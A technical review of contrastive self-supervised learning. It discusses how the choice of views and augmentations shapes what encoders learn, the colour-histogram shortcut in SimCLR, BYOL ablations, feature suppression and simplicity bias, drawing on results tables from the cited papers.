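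A third experiment split each image into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blur removed. $I_{\text{NCE}}$ was highest at a blur width of 0.7. Widening the blur beyond that lowered $I_{\text{NCE}}$, while accuracy rose to a peak at 1.0 and then fell. Narrowing the blur below 0.7 lowered both. The same reduction in $I_{\text{NCE}}$ can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on what the views stop sharing, and Tian and colleagues conclude that mutual information "is not the whole story".

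*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* varied the strength of the usual augmentations on ImageNet. Cropping worked best when the smallest crop allowed covered 0.2 of the image. The value of 0.08 that is common in supervised training could lower accuracy by more than a percentage point. Among colour distortion strengths from 0.125 to 2.5, the best was about 1.0, which SimCLR already used.

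They then built a stronger set of augmentations, *InfoMin Aug*, which adds randomly chosen further distortions and a branch that shuffles pieces of the image like a jigsaw puzzle. With a ResNet-50 it reached 73.0% in linear evaluation, against 69.3% for SimCLR with the same network. (SimCLR's 76.5% came from a network four times as wide.) Not all of that gain is due to the views. MoCo v2, which used the same training framework and also made 800 passes through the data, reached 71.1%, so the fairer margin is about two points. In shorter runs, the jigsaw branch raised accuracy from 63.6% to 65.9%, and replacing a linear output layer with a small network raised it further to 67.3%. Before they added the jigsaw branch, accuracy had still been rising with each stronger combination of augmentations, so they had not yet reached the part of the curve where accuracy falls.

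In *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*, Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) found a similar peak on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate model for each of many kinds of view and measured how often an image's nearest neighbour in the representation belonged to the same category. The results formed a rough parabola when plotted against estimated mutual information. Flipping the image or turning it grey removed too little information, very small crops removed too much, and the best views removed an intermediate amount.

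Their toy example shows how both too little and too much augmentation hurt. The inputs are points on two intertwined spirals, the views add random noise to the coordinates, and the task is to tell which spiral a point is on. With no noise, the loss is low but a linear classifier does little better than guessing. Accuracy improves up to a noise level of 0.4. Beyond that, points from different spirals often produce the same view, and accuracy drops back towards chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that different inputs should share some views, but not too many. This matches HaoChen and colleagues' graph picture, in which chains of overlapping views connect the inputs in a cluster.

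A peak in the middle is not strong evidence for the proposition, though. Identical views make matching trivial and independent views make it impossible, so almost any theory would predict that the best views lie between those extremes. The proposition predicts more specifically that the peak occurs where the shared information equals $I(x;y)$, which is 3.3 bits for ten equally common categories, as in STL-10. These experiments found where accuracy peaked but did not test whether the views shared that amount of information there.

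### Training a network to make the views

Tuning augmentations by hand is slow, and it may not carry over to new kinds of data. Tian and colleagues therefore tried to learn the views. A small network $g$ converts each pixel's three colour values into three new ones, and the program again splits the result into one channel and two. The conversion is invertible, so $g$ can't reduce the overlap simply by erasing the image. Two encoders try to match the views while $g$ tries to make matching hard:

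$$\min_g \max_{f_1,f_2}\; I_{\text{NCE}}\big(g(X)_1;\, g(X)_{2:3}\big)$$

This usually overshot the sweet spot, and results varied a lot between runs with the same settings. The objective matches the proposition's but drops the constraint that both views contain the information about the label. Because $g$ is invertible, that information survives somewhere in the three channels, but $g$ can still move all of it into one view.

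With labels for some of the images, the researchers could restore the constraint. They added two classifiers, one for each view, and trained $g$ to keep both accurate while still making the views hard to match. They then froze $g$ and trained a fresh encoder on its views without labels. As a control they also trained a generator with the classifiers alone. STL-10 accuracy, in per cent, came out as follows:

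| How the views were made | Starting from RGB | Starting from YDbDr |
|---|---|---|
| Plain channel split | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 86.6 ± 0.2 |
| Reduce overlap, no labels | 82.4 ± 3.2 | 84.3 ± 0.5 |
| Keep label information only | 79.9 ± 1.5 | 78.5 ± 2.3 |
| Both | 86.0 ± 0.6 | 87.0 ± 0.3 |

The combined objective clearly beats either half alone, which is the paper's best support for the form of the proposition. Its practical value is more modest. Starting from RGB, the generator needed 5,000 labels to come close to the accuracy that a plain split of YDbDr gives without any labels. Starting from YDbDr, it gained 0.4 points, about the size of the variation between runs. With larger networks, the learned views consistently beat the raw ones, and accuracy reached 94%.

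### When somebody knows the task

The InfoMin principle suits medical imaging because the task is often fixed in advance. *Augmentation Strategy for DINO in Glaucoma Classification* (Meena and Seelamantula, 2026) uses it to design views of the retina. The signs of glaucoma are mostly at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and a random crop may miss the disc. Two crops can then share the texture of the retina but nothing relevant to the diagnosis.

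They worked with DINO, a method in which a *student* network learns to match the outputs of a *teacher* network for other crops of the same image. Only the student learns directly, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In the redesigned version, the teacher receives two close crops of the disc with the blood vessels painted out, and the student receives three crops at different scales that all contain the disc. The researchers compared this with ordinary DINO trained on their collection of retinal images. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, and averaged it over seven datasets:

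| Views | Classifier trained on about 1,200 labelled images | Classifier trained on about 78,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DINO | 0.788 | 0.780 |
| Redesigned views | 0.818 | 0.836 |
| Redesigned, vessels left in | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| Redesigned, teacher and student swapped | 0.741 | 0.749 |

So knowing the task helped, although ordinary DINO still did slightly better on one dataset in each column. Using this knowledge also requires two trained models, one to find the disc and another to find the vessels.

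Painting out the vessels removes excess information more directly than the other changes, but it added only about 0.005 on average. The clearest gain was on the PAPILA dataset, at 0.045 with the small labelled set. The gain with the large set was 0.029, which was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that excess information matters most when labels are scarce, but PAPILA is only one of seven datasets.

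The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the principle. Swapping the roles, so that the student gets the close crops and the teacher the wide ones, gave a worse result than ordinary DINO. Mutual information is symmetric, so $I(v_1;v_2)$ gives no reason to prefer either assignment. Meena and Seelamantula attribute the difference to the networks' roles. The teacher supplies the targets, which should be free of irrelevant detail, whereas the student has to learn to find the relevant part of a whole image because it will be given whole images later.

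Quan, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Information-guided pixel augmentation for pixel-wise contrastive learning*, adapted the principle to finding anatomical landmarks in X-rays. They estimated how much grey-level information two patches around the same landmark share and used this estimate to set the augmentation strength, distorting detailed regions less and plain ones more. They also sampled plain regions less often. Together, these changes cut the average error on head X-rays from 2.85 to 2.31 mm for a model that learns from one labelled example.

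None of this is possible for a general-purpose encoder, because the constraint in *What Makes for Good Views* refers to $y$, and there is no $y$ during training. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models* (2025) accordingly describes designing optimal views as infeasible without a known task. It replaces the condition with a looser one, that the views share a reasonable amount of information relevant to as many tasks as possible. This condition is sensible, but it no longer determines a best pair of views.

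### What the estimate measures

The horizontal axis of all these curves is an estimate computed from a trained network's loss. The estimate can't exceed $\log K$, which is 16 bits for the 65,536 negatives in the ImageNet experiments. It also depends on the encoder. For the same views of Saunshi and colleagues' photographs with added pixels, it would be much higher with a vision transformer than with a ResNet.

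Tian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and vary only the views within each plot, which makes the points comparable. But a low value can still mean either that the views share little information or that the network can't find what they share. In some cases we can tell from theory which way the shared information can change. For example, keeping one colour channel of the first view and the other two of the second can't increase what the views share. This guarantee doesn't apply to a change from one colour format to another. The curves may then mainly show that matching can be too easy or too hard for a given network, which would still be useful to know.

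Wu and colleagues found evidence that a better estimate of mutual information and a better representation are separate goals. They made the model pick out the true partner from images that already looked similar to it, which loosens the bound on mutual information. In a small example with a true value of 0.020, ordinary InfoNCE gave 0.013, and restricting the negatives to the most similar half gave less than 0.0001. Yet harder negatives improved the representation. On CIFAR-10, the best simple version, which also left out the very closest images, raised accuracy from 81.2% to 84.7%.

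Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, questioned whether mutual information explains the success of these methods at all. Invertible encoders lose no information, so they all preserve everything the views share, but some gave good accuracy and others poor. They also found that looser bounds could give better representations, and that architectures with the same $I_{\text{NCE}}$ could differ in accuracy. They argue that much of the success comes from the architecture and from the similarity of the loss to *metric learning*, an older family of methods that place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart.

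This matters for InfoMin because its definitions measure how much information is present, not how easily a classifier can use it. At the exact sweet spot, the difference would hardly matter, because the encoder would have one output per category, and a linear classifier can always separate a handful of distinct points by assigning each input to the nearest one. Real encoders keep far more information than the label, so the arrangement of their outputs matters a great deal.

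Measured mutual information may still be useful for choosing pairs. *Mutual Information guided Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses it to select a second patch from the same scene as an additional partner, and reports a consistent improvement from the selected patches on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Adding a random patch instead helped only sometimes.

### Tasks outside the overlap

The proposition also assumes that encoders are minimal, keeping only what the views share, but there are reasons to doubt this. In the simulations of von Kügelgen and colleagues, encoders used spare output coordinates to encode style. In SimCLR, the representation before the small output network can keep information that doesn't help reduce the loss.

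Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, think that trained encoders nevertheless come close to discarding everything the views don't share. They tested two versions of a penalty meant to remove this unshared information. Neither changed accuracy on any of seven datasets by more than 0.7 points, so they infer that there was little left to remove. But this is a weak test, because the penalty is the squared distance between the outputs for the two views, and contrastive training already brings those outputs together.

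Their main argument is that minimality, which makes the proposition work for one task, does damage on others. Let $T$ be what a later task needs and $z_1^{\min}$ the output of a minimal sufficient encoder. Then

$$I(v_1;T) = I(z_1^{\min};T) + I(v_1;T\mid v_2)$$

The last term is the information about the task that the first view has and the second lacks, and a minimal encoder loses all of it. Suppose the first view is an untouched toy picture, the second is a grey copy, and the later task is to name the colour. The first view carries one bit about the answer and the second carries none, so the minimal encoder keeps none. An encoder that recorded both shape and colour would also be sufficient, and it would solve the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a video and its soundtrack, which may share enough information to identify a person but not enough to track an object across the screen.

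Since the later task is unknown, they propose keeping more information about the input in general. One way is to train the model to reconstruct each view from its representation as well as to match the pair. Linear evaluation, in per cent, gave these results:

| Training images | Test | SimCLR | SimCLR with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 42.8 | 54.2 |
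| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 92.4 | 95.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| ImageNet | Flowers | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| ImageNet | Traffic signs | 95.3 | 96.5 |

The extra information makes almost no difference on the dataset used for training, but it can make a large difference on others. That difference is much smaller after training on ImageNet, which is bigger and more varied. Too much weight on reconstruction lowers accuracy again, presumably because it brings back irrelevant detail. *Towards Comprehensive Information-theoretic Multi-view Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of most information-theoretic multi-view methods, which assume that the information common to all views is both necessary and sufficient for later tasks and so neglect predictive information found in only one view.

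Longer training made the problem worse. As training increased from 100 to 600 passes through CIFAR-10, SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose but its average accuracy on the other datasets fell. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the shared information. They found something similar in ordinary supervised training, where the label takes the place of the second view. A second version of their extra term, which avoids reconstruction, left a supervised network's CIFAR-10 accuracy at about 93% but raised its accuracy on flowers from 46.1% to 53.2%.

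## Why SimCLR combines cropping with colour distortion

Chen and colleagues chose the usual augmentations for photographs in 2020 by testing common transformations on ImageNet, singly and in pairs, rather than deriving them from a theory of shared information. Most later methods kept these augmentations, as Mansfield, Afkanpour and colleagues (2023) note in *Random Field Augmentations for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. Cropping and colour distortion worked far better together than either did alone. Chen and colleagues suspected that a network trained on crops alone matches them by colour and learns little else. That explanation is now standard, though much of the evidence for it is indirect.

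### Testing transformations in pairs

ImageNet's photographs differ in size, so the program has to crop and resize them in any case, which makes it hard to see what another transformation does without cropping. Chen and colleagues therefore cropped every photograph once to a fixed size and treated the result as the input. One view was this picture unchanged, and the other was the same picture after one or two further transformations. ("Cropping alone" here means that one view is a crop of the other.) For each combination they trained a ResNet-50 and ran a linear evaluation on ImageNet. Transforming only one view lowers accuracy, but they did not expect it to change how the transformations compare. The results, in per cent, were:

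| Transformation of one view | On its own | After cropping |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 33.1 | |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch) | 25.6 | 33.9 |
| Colour distortion | 18.8 | 56.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 9.8 | 39.9 |
| Sobel filter (picks out edges) | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Blur | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| Rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 2.6 | 30.2 |

No single transformation produced a good representation, even though the network could match the positive pairs almost perfectly. Combining two transformations made the matching harder and the representation much better. Applying colour distortion before cropping gives 55.8% accuracy, nearly the same as cropping first.

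### The colour histogram

A colour histogram counts an image's pixels at each intensity, regardless of their position. Two crops from opposite ends of a beach photograph may have no object in common, but their histograms look alike because both crops are mostly pale yellow and blue, while crops of a forest have a different histogram. If histograms are distinctive enough to identify a crop's partner among thousands of negatives, learning what the photographs show would reduce the training loss very little. The histogram is then a *shortcut*, a shared feature that satisfies the training objective but does not serve the intended task.

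Colour distortion randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue (*colour jitter*) and sometimes converts the picture to greyscale. Each view is distorted separately, so their colour histograms no longer match. Used alone, colour distortion leaves every edge in place, so the network can still easily match the views by the positions of their edges. Cropping prevents this by changing those positions.

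In 2020, there was little direct evidence that networks match crops by their pixel intensities. Chen and colleagues plotted these intensities for several crops of two photographs. Without colour distortion, the plots were enough to tell which photograph a crop came from. The researchers wrote that networks "may exploit this shortcut", but called this a conjecture. Their ablation measured only classification accuracy, so it can't show which feature the network used to match crops.

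Google Research's later account, *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR*, gives matching colour histograms as an example of the trivial agreement that combining transformations prevents, and no longer calls this a conjecture.

The table of pairs fits the conjecture fairly well. Colour distortion is the best partner for cropping, and the second best is the Sobel filter, which also destroys the distribution of colours. Cutout, blur and rotation largely preserve that distribution, and adding them to cropping raises accuracy by at most two points. The Sobel filter may help for some other reason, but a rule that more distortion is better would not explain why rotating the image lowers accuracy.

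### Why a labelled classifier prefers weaker distortion

Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of the colour distortion, this time transforming both views, and trained ordinary supervised networks with the same augmentations. ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Augmentation | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Colour strength 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| Colour strength 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
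| Colour strength 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Colour strength 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| Colour strength 1, with blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| AutoAugment | 61.1 | 77.1 |

SimCLR improves with each increase in distortion, while the supervised network gradually gets worse. Some of that decline is due to training for only 90 passes through the data, since training the supervised networks for longer improves their results with strong augmentation by about half a point.

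The histogram account could explain the difference. A supervised network has to output the category, and a histogram seldom reveals whether a photograph shows a spaniel or a terrier. Colour distortion therefore has no comparable shortcut to block, and it removes evidence that helps with some categories, such as lemons and oranges. In SimCLR, the augmentations define the task, and weak ones let the network solve it by colour.

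AutoAugment is a more elaborate set of augmentations, which its developers found by an automated search for those that improved supervised training. It gave the best supervised result in the table, but with SimCLR it did no better than colour distortion at a quarter of full strength. The search did not select for transformations that disrupt the colour histogram, because they don't help a network trained with labels.

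Tian and colleagues found that increasing colour distortion stops helping at a strength of about 1. When Mansfield and colleagues added colour jitter that varies smoothly across the image to SimCLR's usual augmentations, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 70.5%. Local shifts in pixel position raised it to 72.2%.

SimCLR trains without labels, but Chen and colleagues used labels to choose its augmentations, comparing them by accuracy on ImageNet. Mansfield and colleagues count this as a shortcoming, because the augmentations that suit ImageNet may not suit other tasks.

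### Removing colour distortion from BYOL

If the shortcut works by telling the true partner from the negatives, a method without negatives might be less vulnerable to it. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, the paper that introduced BYOL. In BYOL, an *online* network learns to predict what a *target* network outputs for the other view. As with DINO's teacher, the target's weights are a running average of the online network's. Grill and colleagues removed augmentations from BYOL and from their own reproduction of SimCLR, and measured ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, after 300 passes through the data:

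| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 67.9 | 72.5 |
| Without colour jitter | 63.7 | 71.8 |
| Without greyscale | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| Without either | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Crops and colour distortion only | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Crops and blur only | 41.7 | 61.1 |
| Crops only | 40.3 | 59.4 |

SimCLR loses 22.2 points without any colour distortion, and BYOL loses 9.1. Jitter and greyscale can largely replace each other, since SimCLR loses only four to six points when just one is removed. We would expect this from the histogram account, because either one disrupts the match between the two views' colours.

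Grill and colleagues explain the difference between the methods as follows. Once the colour histogram is enough to identify the matching view, SimCLR's loss doesn't reward learning anything further. BYOL's online network has to predict whatever the target's output contains, so training encourages it to keep other features even when both views have the same histogram. This doesn't explain how those features get into the target, whose weights come from the online network. Another of their experiments suggests an answer. A network trained to predict the outputs of a fixed network with random weights reached 18.8% accuracy, compared with 1.4% for the random network itself. Even a random network's output evidently contains enough information about the image to make predicting it useful, and BYOL can build on that as the target improves.

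The harm done by the shortcut therefore depends on the training method as well as the views. Using crops alone widens the gap between BYOL and SimCLR from 4.6 points to 19.1, even though the two views share the same information under either method. The choice of method tends to matter less when the augmentations are good. *Augmentations vs Algorithms* (2024) compared several popular methods and found that new losses and prediction networks often changed accuracy by less than 1%, while better augmentations added 2 to 4%.

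It is less clear that negatives explain why SimCLR depends more on its augmentations than BYOL does. BYOL also differs from SimCLR in having a target network and a predictor. Grill and colleagues added negatives to BYOL without losing accuracy after retuning the temperature, but they did not repeat the augmentation ablation on that version. The method in *Barlow Twins* (2021) also has no negatives, but it lost accuracy when the researchers removed augmentations, as SimCLR does. Barlow Twins and SimCLR both have an explicit spread term, which BYOL lacks, and this may be the more relevant difference.

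BYOL is still partly affected by this problem. On CIFAR-10, it lost 3.4 points without colour jitter, according to *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022). The drop was only 0.61 points when the network also had to predict how far an image had been rotated. A colour histogram doesn't help with that task because rotating an image leaves its histogram unchanged.

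### Later evidence about colour

Experiments can test the shortcut explanation. If it is right, a network trained on crops alone should encode colour and, as a result, less about the objects, and colour distortion should remove the colour information.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about colour distortion in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*. They trained SimSiam, another method without negatives, on STL-10 photographs with different strengths of colour jitter. The estimated mutual information between the representation and the image's colour histogram fell as the jitter got stronger. This shows that colour distortion reduces the colour information in the representation, as Chen and colleagues intended, but it doesn't show that colour had been keeping the network from learning other features.

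The cleanest evidence for the claim about crops comes from the rendered scenes of von Kügelgen and colleagues, whose colours are known exactly. In a version of the experiment with Barlow Twins, crops alone led the network to encode the background's hue. Colour distortion made it discard hue, and the two together gave high accuracy on the object's class. The explanation predicts this pattern, which appeared even though Barlow Twins uses no negative examples. But these scenes are much simpler than photographs, and a background with a single hue is an unusually easy cue for matching views.

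Views from generative models provide an indirect check. The generated views in *A Mutual Information Perspective on Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models* already differ in colour, so colour distortion should have no matching histograms to destroy. Removing colour jitter and greyscale from the remaining augmentations increased accuracy in every case.

In *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2023) found that crops plus greyscale perform nearly as well as the full set of augmentations, and that greyscale makes the largest difference to both SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Greyscale removes hue but keeps much of the pattern of light and dark, so brightness may be a weaker cue than colour itself. They also object that earlier ablations changed one factor at a time without retuning the rest, which can make a method look more fragile than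 it is.

In the most extreme experiment, SimCLR had Gaussian noise as its only augmentation and a single negative, a small patch cut from the same image as the positive pair. It performed almost as well as ordinary SimCLR on several tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the histogram account, because a patch of the same image presumably has similar colours, so a colour histogram would be a poor way to tell it from the positive partner. The need for colour distortion seems to depend on what the negatives look like. It also depends on scale, since *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that crops alone give comparable results with enough data and training.

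Some reliance on colour may survive the usual augmentations. In *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning*, Zhuang (2023) compared three cross-view agreement models, trained with colour jitter, with a supervised model on CIFAR-10. Zhuang examined 265 images that the supervised model classified correctly and the other three all got wrong in the same way, such as a brown aeroplane classified as a horse. In the three models' representations, an image's nearest neighbours were closer to it in hue, with an average distance between hue histograms of 27 to 29, compared with 33 for the supervised model. But Zhuang chose these images because the three models failed on them. On the full test set, turning the images grey lowered the three models' accuracy by 3.4 to 4.4 points and the supervised model's by 5.4, which suggests that the three models depend less on colour.

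There is also an explanation of the ablation that needs no shortcut. Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved a bound on the classification loss of a simple classifier built on the representation. Apart from a correction for negatives that happen to belong to the same class, it adds two distances to the contrastive loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\min_{a'}\big\|f(a(x))-f(a'(x'))\big\| \;+\; 5\,\mathbb{E}\,\max_{a,a'}\big\|f(a(x))-f(a'(x))\big\|$$

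Here $x$ and $x'$ are different images of the same class, and $a$ and $a'$ are augmentations. The first distance measures how close augmentation can bring the two images, and the second how far apart it can push two views of one image. Stronger augmentation reduces the first and increases the second, so some intermediate strength is best. On this account, colour distortion helps because it connects different images. A red car and a blue car look different even in tight crops of the door, but after random recolouring the crops can be nearly identical. HaoChen and colleagues' chains of overlapping views connect images in the same way.

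Both mechanisms may operate at once, and both predict that cropping and colour distortion will work best together. None of these experiments separates the two, which would require training on photographs with crops alone and measuring how much of the network's success at matching comes from the histogram.

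## When several features are shared and only some are learned

A photograph contains too many features for anyone to control exactly which ones two views share. Tian and colleagues got around this with synthetic videos, a dataset they call Colorful Moving-MNIST. In each video a handwritten digit drifts across a fixed background photograph and bounces off the edges. The first view is a run of frames, and the second is a single image based on a later frame. The researchers kept some of that frame's three properties (the digit's class, its position and the background) and picked the others at random. Linear evaluation then gave these errors for each property:

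| What the views share | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 88.2 | 53.9 | 16.3 |
| Background and position | 88.8 | 53.8 | 15.9 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |

Guessing gives an error of about 90% for the digit and the background. When the views share one property, the encoder does best on that property. But when they share the digit, background and position, the digit error rises from 16.8% to 88.8%, even though the views still share the digit. Competition with the digit also makes position harder to learn. When the views share both, the position error is 13.7 pixels, no better than when they share only the digit.

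The loss rewards learning a feature only if the views share it, but the encoder may not learn every shared feature. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background contains most of the shared bits, which makes it a shortcut. A digit's class narrows down the candidates for the matching view by a factor of ten at most, whereas a background photograph can identify the match almost by itself. This is called *feature suppression*, because one feature keeps the network from learning another available feature.

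### How an easy feature uses up the gradient

The InfoNCE gradient suggests a mechanism. Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns to the true partner. Differentiating the loss with respect to the similarity of the positive pair gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s(v_1,v_2)} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

Once the model reliably finds the partner, $p$ is close to 1 and almost no gradient is left for learning anything else. Suppose each input comes with a random $n$-bit number that both views share and the encoder reads perfectly. With 1,024 candidates, the average $p$ is then about 0.03 for 5 bits, 0.63 for 10 bits and 0.98 for 15 bits. At 15 bits, the pull on the positive pair is less than 2% of its full strength.

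Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, appended random bits to images as extra channels, each with the same value at every pixel, and applied SimCLR's augmentations only to the colour channels. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 added bits were enough to make the network ignore the photograph completely. Larger batches, other contrastive losses and a memory of earlier negatives didn't prevent this. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so the batch has to double to compensate, and 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

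BYOL had the same problem in preliminary runs. It has no negatives and no $p$, so the calculation above can't be the whole explanation. The bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input and so needs more than a single feature that identifies it.

How easy a feature is to learn depends on the network. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiment, a ResNet did not use a few pseudorandom pixels that identified each photograph, but here a ResNet relied on the added bits. Small sliding filters can presumably detect a channel with one constant value much more easily than a few pixels.

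Chen, Luo and Li also tested more natural competing features. They pasted copies of a handwritten digit onto each ImageNet photograph and varied how many distinct digits the training set contained. With more digits, the representation became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the photographs' categories. A supervised network's accuracy on the categories hardly changed.

In another test they placed two digits on a canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. Accuracy on the small digit, in per cent, was:

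| Width of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1 | 98.7 | 97.8 |
| 40 pixels | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.2 |
| 60 pixels | 99.1 | 24.9 | 88.5 |
| 80 pixels | 99.0 | 20.3 | 39.9 |

An untrained network scores 16.5%, so at the higher temperature SimCLR learns almost nothing about the small digit. Having several objects in the picture doesn't cause this by itself, since SimCLR handled eight digits of equal size well.

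### Making the partner harder to find

If an easy feature uses up the gradient, making the matching harder should help the encoder learn the others. Robinson and colleagues tested this on images with ten possible colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They first trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings. The encoders with a lower loss represented colour better but shape and texture worse. Colour is the easy feature here, since a linear classifier can read it fairly well even from an untrained network.

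They then made the task harder in two ways, by lowering the temperature and by choosing negatives that the encoder already found similar to the first view. Both changes made the encoder better at representing shape and texture but worse at representing colour. Robinson and colleagues proved an idealised version of this trade-off, in which every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses a feature if all the candidates agree with the first view on it. In the toy pictures, if the negatives for a red square are always red, colour doesn't help the encoder find the square's partner. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the same effect with a bird and a plane photographed against the same sky, where training the encoder to separate the two images also pushes it to suppress the sky.

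To avoid the trade-off, Robinson and colleagues proposed *implicit feature modification*. They subtract a small constant $\varepsilon$ from the true partner's similarity and add it to each negative's similarity, then recompute InfoNCE and average the result with the ordinary loss. Changing the similarities this way is equivalent to shifting the outputs in the direction that most increases the loss. The shift lowers $p$, so some gradient remains even after the encoder has learned an easy feature.

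The method improved the learning of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested, with no extra computation. The gains were smaller on real data. Accuracy on a hundred-category subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at best. On lung scans, the fraction of variance explained in one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615. With the same $\varepsilon$, however, the share of emphysema grades predicted to within one grade fell from 81.8% to 80.6%, so the method did not remove the trade-off entirely.

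Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, found a similar dependence on the negatives in a model that matches two views, a sound clip and its caption. Training on a large collection of spoken words and read speech raised keyword-spotting accuracy from 13.3% to 89.4% but lowered emotion-recognition accuracy from 34.8% to 21.1%. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions name an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter left emotion accuracy at 21.0%, while 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in six emotions raised it to 50.8%.

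Tonmoy argues that a caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" mentions an emotion, but the ducks are enough to find the right clip. When the sentences are fixed, finding the clip requires tone of voice. To test this, Tonmoy kept the audio of the larger collection and replaced its 25,392 distinct captions with 16 that describe only the tone. Emotion accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.0%, averaged over three runs, and keyword accuracy fell by about three points. Grouping clips with similar scenes into the same batch had no such effect, presumably because their captions still differed in small details.

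This is good evidence that mentioning a feature in both views isn't enough for a model to learn it, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in general. The new captions amount to emotion labels, and both the twelve-sentence recordings and the main emotion test use actors. On a test with improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

### Simplicity bias

Gradients that vanish too early explain why training may stop short, but not why it favours one feature over another when both would lower the loss equally. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attribute this preference to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. In their theory, the simplest solution is the one with the smallest *norm*, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

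Suppose a linear encoder receives each toy picture as two numbers, $\pm 2$ for colour and $\pm 1$ for shape, and the augmentation changes neither. Both features then have an eigenvalue of 1 in HaoChen and colleagues' graph, so an encoder with one centred output can reach the lowest loss using either. To produce an output of $\pm 1$, it needs a weight of $\tfrac12$ on colour or a weight of 1 on shape. The smallest-norm solution therefore uses colour.

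Xue and colleagues proved a general version for linear encoders trained with the spectral loss. If there are more features than outputs, the smallest-norm solution keeps the features that vary most across images and gives the others a weight of zero, even when one of them determines the class. Another solution with the same loss does learn the class. Adding outputs solves this problem. But if every training image has its own irrelevant feature, such as a unique background, and the augmentation preserves it while slightly disturbing the class feature, the smallest-norm solution ignores the class however many outputs there are.

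Their experiments with neural networks agree with both results. With one random bit added to CIFAR-100 photographs, increasing the network's width from 4 to 128 raised accuracy on the hundred categories from 11.7% to 38.5%. Widening also enlarges the rest of the network, so the extra outputs may not account for the whole gain. On handwritten digits with 15 random bits, more outputs didn't help. The link to training is less certain than the theorems, because nobody has proved that gradient descent finds the smallest-norm solution for this loss.

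Labels help, but training with them can also suppress features. Xue and colleagues trained a network with a contrastive loss that treats images of the same class as positive pairs, using only CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes. The network at first also learned to separate the 100 finer categories, but it began to lose this ability after about 200 passes through the data. Combining this loss with the unsupervised one raised accuracy on the finer categories from 26.1% to 41.4%.

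*Whence the Voice?* (2026) finds simplicity bias in a model that locates two sound sources in a video. The model's attention mask shifts toward the source whose sound and image initially match more strongly, and the other source then receives hardly any gradient.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the bias in supervised learning in terms of description length. A complex feature takes more bits to describe than a simple one, so it is worth learning only when the dataset is large enough for its better predictions to save more than those extra bits. More data can therefore shift a network from a shortcut to a complex feature, but only if the complex feature predicts something the shortcut doesn't. If the same reasoning applies to contrastive training, it would be consistent with Tonmoy's failed attempt to teach emotion by adding more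 clips.

Simple features aren't always bad, as *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) points out, since they often survive small changes in appearance better. Nor is a suppressed feature always absent. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a feature counts as suppressed if no weighted sum of the outputs reproduces it exactly, even though a more flexible classifier might still recover it. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that features learned early tend to be more prominent in a representation, and that training on the harder feature first narrows the gap. (Prominence, or salience, also matters for truth probes in language models.)

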